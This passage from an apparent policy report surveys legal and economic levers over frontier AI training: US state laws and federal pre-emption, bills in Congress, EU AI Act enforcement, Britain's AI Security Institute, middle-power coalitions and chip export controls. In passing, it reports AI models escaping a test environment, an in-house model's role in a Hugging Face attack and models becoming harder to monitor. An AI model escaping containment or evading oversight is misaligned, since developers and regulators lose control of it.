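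Chinese developers may escape the state laws altogether. Moonshot trained the base model for Kimi K2 on about 15.5 trillion tokens, using 32 billion parameters for each token. At roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, this took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3% of the threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three times as many parameters in total. If Moonshot also tripled both the parameters used per token and the training data, initial training would take about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about a quarter of the threshold. Reinforcement learning also counts towards the total and could push it higher. Even if a model crossed the threshold, Illinois would have trouble collecting a fine from a company in Beijing with no American assets.

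### The dispute over pre-emption

Federal law overrides state law where Congress intends it to, which lawyers call pre-emption. The Trump administration and many technology companies want Congress to use this power against state AI laws. Their first big attempt was Senator Ted Cruz's proposal in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, on an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, counts a second failure that December. By the following spring Republicans were trying again by attaching pre-emption to bills on children's safety online, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

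Trump has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over these laws, including on the ground that they burden interstate commerce. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws he called onerous. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had still not produced the list of offending laws that was supposed to guide the lawsuits, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws.

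The pressure had some effect in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination, not frontier risks. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, Colorado replaced it with a milder law before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted at the end of November that none of the administration's measures was a statute. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois therefore remain valid.

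Any future state attempt to limit training is more exposed to federal preemption. The White House's March framework for Congress said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The framework would let local authorities keep deciding where data centres go. A bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models, but let states keep regulating how people use them. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah. But he also thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

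In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains a narrower freeze. It would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan now wants the federal rules to be a minimum. If Congress required an audit every two years, for instance, Illinois could keep its yearly audit, but the federal rule would override a state law that required one every five years. Comparing whole laws would be harder. A state might have a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but a narrower definition of an incident, and someone would have to decide which law protected people more.

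### The bills in Congress

By mid-September members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The FRONTIER Act would give officials the most direct say over training. Large developers would have to publish information about their models, manage severe risks, report incidents and submit to reviews by government-licensed organisations. If a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its AI development, and a company that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*).

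This power would solve the legal problem that a president faces under existing statutes, but its use would still depend on the same officials. If the bill had been law in the summer, Lutnick would have decided whether to suspend OpenAI's training. A reluctant secretary could also use the word "imminent" as an easy reason to wait. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

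Under the FRONTIER Act, training continues unless an official acts. Congress could reverse that default by requiring developers to get a licence before any training run above a compute threshold, much as drug companies need approval before they sell a medicine. An administration that wanted fast progress could still approve every application, but it would be formally responsible for each approval.

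Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a more drastic bill on 3 September, which would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. The ban would not rely on a commerce secretary to declare an emergency. Their definition of superintelligence includes systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" and systems capable of overthrowing the US government. Developers usually find out what a model can do after training it, so to enforce the ban on development, inspectors would need an earlier warning sign, such as the amount of compute or the results of tests on smaller models.

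Other proposals are more modest. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to suspend or shut down those systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents.

All of these bills have little time left. Any that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. When Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on the FRONTIER Act in September, it was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Trahan has been rewriting it since then. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, according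 to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Who can block them

In January the Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, by Lau and colleagues' count. If a bill reaches the House floor, they can pass it without Republican votes. But it usually needs a committee's approval first, and the committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing. The original Obernolte-Trahan draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, so the sponsors split it into 11 bills. A majority of the House can force a bill out of committee by signing a petition, but members seldom want to antagonise a chair from their own party.

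Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. Some incoming chairs are lobbying against it because they would lose control of AI policy. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer remained Democratic leader on 1 December by defeating Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. They could change that rule with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Approving a treaty also takes two-thirds of the Senate.

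They might avoid that contest by attaching an AI measure to a bill Trump wants to sign. At the end of November, members from both parties were trying to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. A limit on training would be a much bigger measure to add to another bill. If it did become law, though, the obstacles that now protect developers would make it hard to repeal, since a repeal bill would have to get past the same people.

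Committees can investigate without the president's consent or 60 votes in the Senate. From January, Democratic chairs will be able to subpoena companies' internal documents and question their executives under oath. Senator Ed Markey has promised a very large number of subpoenas. These could show the public what a company knew about the risks of a training run before starting it, though they cannot stop the run.

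### What would make them act

Voters have given Congress some reason to take up AI. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the question combined the two subjects, and a voter who blames data centres for a higher electricity bill may have no opinion on how fast companies should develop AI.

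Members also have to think about campaign money. Butler, who runs a privacy group and opposes pre-emption, says the companies put hundreds of millions of dollars into political action committees in 2025, but he gives no breakdown. One committee, Leading the Future, started that August with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It supports uniform national rules, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, so members who sponsor AI safety rules can hope for some help, but they may also be targeted as Bores was.

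Republican leaders have shown little urgency. The day after Amodei published his September essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. A day later, Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Some Republican members of Congress disagree. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen House members and a Republican among its three chairs, though it also promises to protect American leadership in AI.

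The developers support some rules. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law, which passed the state's House 110–0, and OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, and that Congress could move quickly on them. He did not include limits on training among these measures.

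## The EU AI Act and the leverage of other governments

The EU AI Act already does much of what the FRONTIER Act would do in the United States. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to investigate the developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine the companies. General-purpose models are those that can perform many different tasks, and they include the leading models of all twelve frontier developers. None of those developers is European, so strict enforcement would burden foreign companies the most.

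These powers come from the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", which include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. If training Kimi K3.1 Pro took about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model would be over the European threshold but under the state one.

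### From a request to a fine

The Commission's AI Office runs the investigations. It has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the fines, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives much of the procedure. A full case would have four steps:

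1. The AI Office asks the provider for documents or answers. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses or gives misleading information.
2. The Commission evaluates the model or appoints independent experts to do so. It can demand the weights, the source code and any access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did.
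3. The Commission asks the provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
4. The Commission opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. It can then impose a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

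In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings if it has initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. This power is the closest European equivalent to Lutnick's June letter, but it has a much clearer legal basis.

The Commission has 27 members, one from each EU country. Ursula von der Leyen is its president, and Henna Virkkunen is responsible for technology. The Commission can fine a developer without a vote of the European Parliament or the national governments. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

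Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to comply with the Act, and the Commission takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

### What the Commission has done so far

Before August, European officials could examine an American model only if its developer let them. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that they negotiated with OpenAI and Anthropic over access to models with strong hacking abilities and found Anthropic harder to deal with. Both companies did tell the Commission about their models' summer break-ins before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

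The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date seems right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

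One set of questions went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Virkkunen later said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, which she did not identify, had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

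Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic as an investigation. By November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

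All of this belongs to the first of the four steps. In October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. In November a group of non-profits and researchers was still urging EU leaders to move on to evaluations, removals from the market and fines. It also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims about their compute and test results. The Commission is building secure facilities where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

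One possible breach would need little technical work to prove. In May, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site where programmers share software. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report that the Act required. The duty to report serious incidents already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

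### What the largest fine would cost

A developer with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion last year, including €10 billion from the EU, could be fined at most €1.5 billion. That is 500 times the largest fine in Illinois or New York, if a euro and a dollar are worth about the same, but the developer would take in that much revenue in 11 days. The Commission calculates the fine from the previous year's turnover, so if turnover doubles this year, it would take less than six days.

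Leaving Europe would cost the developer €10 billion in sales every year, nearly seven times the fine. If it spends €4 billion a year on serving European customers, it would lose €6 billion in annual profit, still four times the fine. An order to take a model off the market is therefore a much bigger threat to this company than a fine.

That €6 billion also limits what the EU can demand. If the Commission could legally make every developer that sells in Europe slow its training, and this developer expected to lose €8 billion a year by obeying, it would do better to leave the European market. Audits and better security cost far less than €6 billion, so the EU can probably get those.

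### How far the Act reaches inside an American company

Suppose the same developer trains a new model in Texas, never offers it to customers and has its researchers use it to design the next one. The Act's definitions appear not to cover this model, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains. The definition of a "general-purpose AI model" excludes a model that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing it on the market. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time. The Commission therefore has no clear power over the model while it stays inside the company, however capable it becomes.

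The Act also covers the model's earlier development if the company later decides to sell it in Europe. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run, so a company that hopes to sell in Europe has to consider these risks during training. But the Act doesn't limit how large a model can be or how quickly a company can build it.

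An in-house model might also fall under the Act because of how the company uses it. The Act's introduction exempts models used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. If a company used its in-house model to monitor a chatbot it sold to Europeans, the Commission could argue that the exemption did not apply. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope.

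A model that escapes is a harder case, and this has already happened. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack found that an "internal-only research model" played the broadest confirmed role. A Commission official has said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in that attack. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to court cases. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's claim that the Act covers a model's whole life.

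Hardwareluxx reports that specialists doubt the official's reading, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. That exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that an agent that escapes onto the internet is in such conditions, even if nobody intended it. The company would reply that it was running a closed test and the agent broke out. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

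Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest power, withdrawing a model from the market, would be of little use against a model that nobody can buy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also points out that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and is using another. He suggests that regulators could require precautions such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. OpenAI has since done this voluntarily, but a legal requirement would be binding and would apply to the training itself.

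The Commission can question Chinese developers and ban their services from the European market. But a recall would not remove open-weight models that Europeans have already downloaded, and the Commission would have as much trouble collecting a fine as Illinois would.

### American trade pressure

In July the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A year earlier he had threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December 2025 his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States.

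The EU has much more to lose in a trade dispute than it could collect in fines. It exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so each additional percentage point of tariff would come to roughly €5 billion a year, more than three times the largest fine on the imaginary developer. Carmakers and other exporters would bear much of the cost, and they can lobby their own governments to restrain the Commission.

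The Commission fined Google despite earlier threats, so American pressure has not stopped it from enforcing its digital laws. There is also no public evidence that it has held back a penalty under the AI Act, and four months is a short time for a complicated investigation. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wants early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six-month period ends on 2 February 2027.

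European officials also have to consider the European companies that use these models. If the Commission withdrew the best American model, those companies would lose it while their American competitors kept it. The US government can also cut off Europe's access, as it did for 18 days in June, when Fable 5 went offline for everyone. In July, members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about American control over access to frontier models, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

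Von der Leyen has promised to bring the leading developers together to discuss pacing. A Commission spokesperson said the same week that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards, so new European limits on training seem unlikely soon. After the Democrats' victories in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that a weaker Trump would be easier to persuade. Von der Leyen said working with Congress would take time.

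### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain left the EU in 2020, so it cannot use the AI Act. Its AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, has more than 100 technical staff and long experience of testing frontier models. Developers agree to give it access to their models, sometimes before release. The institute can tell developers about weaknesses in those models, warn ministers and publish its findings.

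The institute cannot compel a developer to do anything. A company may refuse to hand over a model or its internal records, release the model before the tests are finished, or ignore the results. The institute cannot fine the company and has no authority over training runs in Britain or anywhere else. It also has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, because they can withdraw their cooperation.

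Parliament could give the institute legal powers with an ordinary statute. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to impose binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but its government has not given the institute legal powers. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British law could directly affect some of the researchers who build Google's models. Google could move the work in response, so ministers who want the jobs and investment have a reason to leave the arrangement voluntary.

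### Pooling markets

Countries too small to bind AI developers alone might be able to do so as a group. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed in October that middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They suggest India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU countries as members. Developers would have to let outsiders test their models before release and submit to independent audits. The countries would share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and could agree on a common programme before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

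The main attraction is that governments with a larger combined market can demand more. The imaginary developer would give up €6 billion of profit a year by leaving the EU. If the other members' markets were worth another €6 billion, leaving them all would cost it €12 billion, so it would accept a condition that cost €8 billion. One shared test would also cost a developer less than a separate test for each country. And since companies usually sell much the same model everywhere, Americans would benefit from the tests even if the US government did nothing.

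The coalition doesn't need permission from Washington or Beijing, and it could start with a few members. More than 30 political leaders have already endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. LaForge and Orr cite nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as evidence that countries can cooperate on such problems. The nuclear example is only partly encouraging, because both superpowers supported the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, while this coalition would be trying to influence the United States and China from outside.

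The coalition would also be hard to hold together. A member that dropped the conditions would get new models sooner and might escape American tariffs. In the example, if members worth more than €4 billion left, the developer would do better to abandon the rest than to accept the €8 billion condition. Members' interests also differ. A country that mainly wants cheap AI for its schools and hospitals may not want to risk losing it over a safety test, and its banks may need the strongest models to find flaws before attackers do.

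Testing before release would not restrict training, but a coalition could also make audits of training a condition of selling anything. This would extend its leverage to the models that are hardest to reach under the AI Act, though developers would resist audits much harder than testing.

### Building a frontier project of their own

Middle powers could more credibly threaten to turn away American models if they had a good one of their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these countries build one together. The memo, published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, is chiefly about independence from the United States and China. It compares a joint project with buying closed models, adopting open ones and supporting national companies, and concludes that only the joint project could reach the frontier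 at a manageable cost.

The economic argument is that a model costs the same to train whether ten million people use it or a billion, so countries can save a great deal by sharing that cost. The memo projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Ten countries could pay for both with $2.7 billion each, though they would need to keep spending to stay at the frontier.

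Abecassis and colleagues also argue that the countries already have much of what they need. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 specialised chips each, and by Barnett's estimate one such site could be enough to train a frontier model. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues expect that good salaries and an inspiring project could persuade many of them to join. They cite the planemaker Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as successful joint ventures.

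These advantages look smaller on closer inspection. Many of the 87 researchers already work in the United States, and those from Canada or France might not move back. According to the memo, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute and the EU has 5%. EU commitments to computing infrastructure total just over €20 billion by the memo's count, roughly 3% of what Goldman Sachs expected five American companies to spend in 2026 alone. Governments would also have to agree on where to put the data centres, who runs the project and who may use the model, while their competitors release new models every few months.

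A successful project would add a thirteenth developer to the frontier, backed by governments that wanted it to catch up, and would not by itself slow anyone down. Any agreement binding every frontier project would then need the consent of those governments as well as Washington and Beijing. But the governments behind the new project would have something to offer in negotiations, because they could promise to restrain it if the others did the same with their own.

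The project would also depend on chips designed by Nvidia and other American companies, and Trump has already threatened to restrict chip exports over digital rules. Those companies in turn depend on suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

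## Chip suppliers and export controls

Every American frontier developer depends on the same few chip suppliers, and a supplier can limit a developer's training by stopping deliveries, whether or not the developer cooperates. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but nobody has yet restricted chip supply to slow American developers.

### From lithography machine to data centre

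Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips, which contain tens of billions of transistors, using specialised software, most of it American. Nvidia has no factory of its own, so it sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints them layer by layer on discs of silicon called wafers. For the finest layers, TSMC uses machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines.

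The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it running. TSMC joins the processor and the memory in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI treats wafers, packaging and memory as the critical components of an AI chip, and TSMC provides the wafers and the packaging. Server makers such as Foxconn and Supermicro then build the chips into computers for data centres.

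| Step | Main firms | Share | Home government |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| Manufacture and packaging | TSMC | About 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and nearly all leading AI processors | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly 100% together in 2025, with SK Hynix above half | South Korea; United States for Micron |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Nvidia over 80% | United States |
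| Data centres | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 | United States |

### Who owns the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) compares different chips by converting them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. By Epoch AI's count, the five companies in the table's last row had increased their combined share from 63% in early 2024 to 71%. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

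The table's figure for Nvidia comes from MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, and probably covers sales to outside customers. It can't be a share of all the compute in use, because Google's own chips (TPUs) came to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the world's total.

The United States is also far ahead when chips are counted by location. Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

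The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that train models on them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five American frontier developers were using in December 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes where they get it.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
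| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

These are rough estimates, and Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 30% of the world's total. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers or runs things like advertising and recommendation systems. A developer that lost its supply of new chips could therefore try to rent or buy chips already in use for other work.

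### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

A country's export controls normally cover goods that leave its territory. American controls also cover some foreign goods, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains. These include goods with enough American content, usually 25%, and, under the foreign direct product rule, certain goods that are the direct product of American technology or equipment.

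If a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, TSMC may need a US licence to deliver it, even if the chip never enters the United States. This is because TSMC's factory uses American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers, which makes the chip a direct product of American equipment. If TSMC ignored the rule, the US government could fine it or cut off its supply of tools and spare parts. The first big target was Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying it within months.

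In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making chips. The bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the equipment rules a year later. The equipment controls had a gap because Chinese chipmakers could replace some American machines with Dutch or Japanese ones.

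Washington pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own exports of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government had kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019 by withholding a licence, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for the best of ASML's older machines too. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment the same year. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) says that when the US Commerce Department added more equipment to its own controls in October 2023, it was apparently trying to match the new Dutch and Japanese restrictions.

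It isn't clear how willingly the two countries joined the controls. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says they saw joining as in their own interest because they shared American concerns about China and valued the alliance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by an opponent of the controls, says Washington pressured them into joining against their will. There may be some truth in both accounts. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so the Dutch government had good reason to resist, but it still joined.

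In December 2024 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment. For some foreign-made machines bound for China, it dropped the 25% minimum for American content, so a single American chip inside a machine could be enough to require a US licence. It also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Allies with similar controls, including the Netherlands and Japan, got exemptions, which they might lose if they relaxed those controls.

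### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

The rules on selling finished chips to China have been much less stable. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay just within the limits, and Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth before Commerce imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. Commerce relented in July. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, according to IFP, an American think tank.

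In December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Evertiq's *Trump approves limited Nvidia H200 AI chip exports to China* (2025) quotes him as saying the policy would protect national security, create jobs and preserve the American lead. He did not allow Nvidia to sell China its two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin.

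Commerce put the decision into a rule in January. It would now consider each licence application for such chips on its merits instead of presuming that it would refuse, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the company's sales to China could not exceed half of its sales for use in the United States, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Testing them there also made it possible to collect the 25%, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but the government could charge a tariff when the chips arrived from Taiwan.

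By May, the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so full orders would have come to around 750,000 H100-equivalents. China had lawfully acquired or made only about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

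Hardly any of these chips reached Chinese data centres, because Beijing held them back. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that in November about 600,000 were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping chips of this generation to China. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied hardest for the sales, had left the company the week before. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia has also set up a board committee on national security and export controls.

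The day before Kress's announcement, Commerce had released a rule on renting chips. Chinese companies had generally been free to rent compute in other countries, so they could train models on controlled chips in Malaysia or Japan. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre they know will provide more than a set amount of compute to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such a company.

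The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives the same figure. At full speed, each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in training. At 40% of that speed, 750 would take about four months to reach 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what the base model of Kimi K2 needed, and about three years to reach the 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP estimated earlier for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A Chinese developer can still rent enough chips for useful experiments, but it would need other chips to train a current model.

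Commerce based the licence requirement on the chips, so it didn't have to argue that renting out a computer is itself an export. Data centres have to find out who owns their customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if a customer refuses to provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. It also says that Commerce wrote the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Parties to existing arrangements have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

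Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for American companies that report on them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations.

### What the controls did to Chinese compute

Smuggling has replaced some of the chips that export controls kept out of China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount smuggled in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that were diverted from legal supply chains, according to indictments and press investigations, and adjusts for doubtful allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers on China's grey market by the volume each one probably sells. The median estimates are 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. Combining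 them gives 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The range is wide largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers assume that about a quarter is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Their estimate is close to earlier ones. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, and Epoch's figure for that year is 169,000.

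Much of the trade in restricted chips apparently runs through companies that look legitimate. American prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which sent many of them to China. Customs records also contain a suspicious gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Some buyers are public bodies. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of larger contracts.

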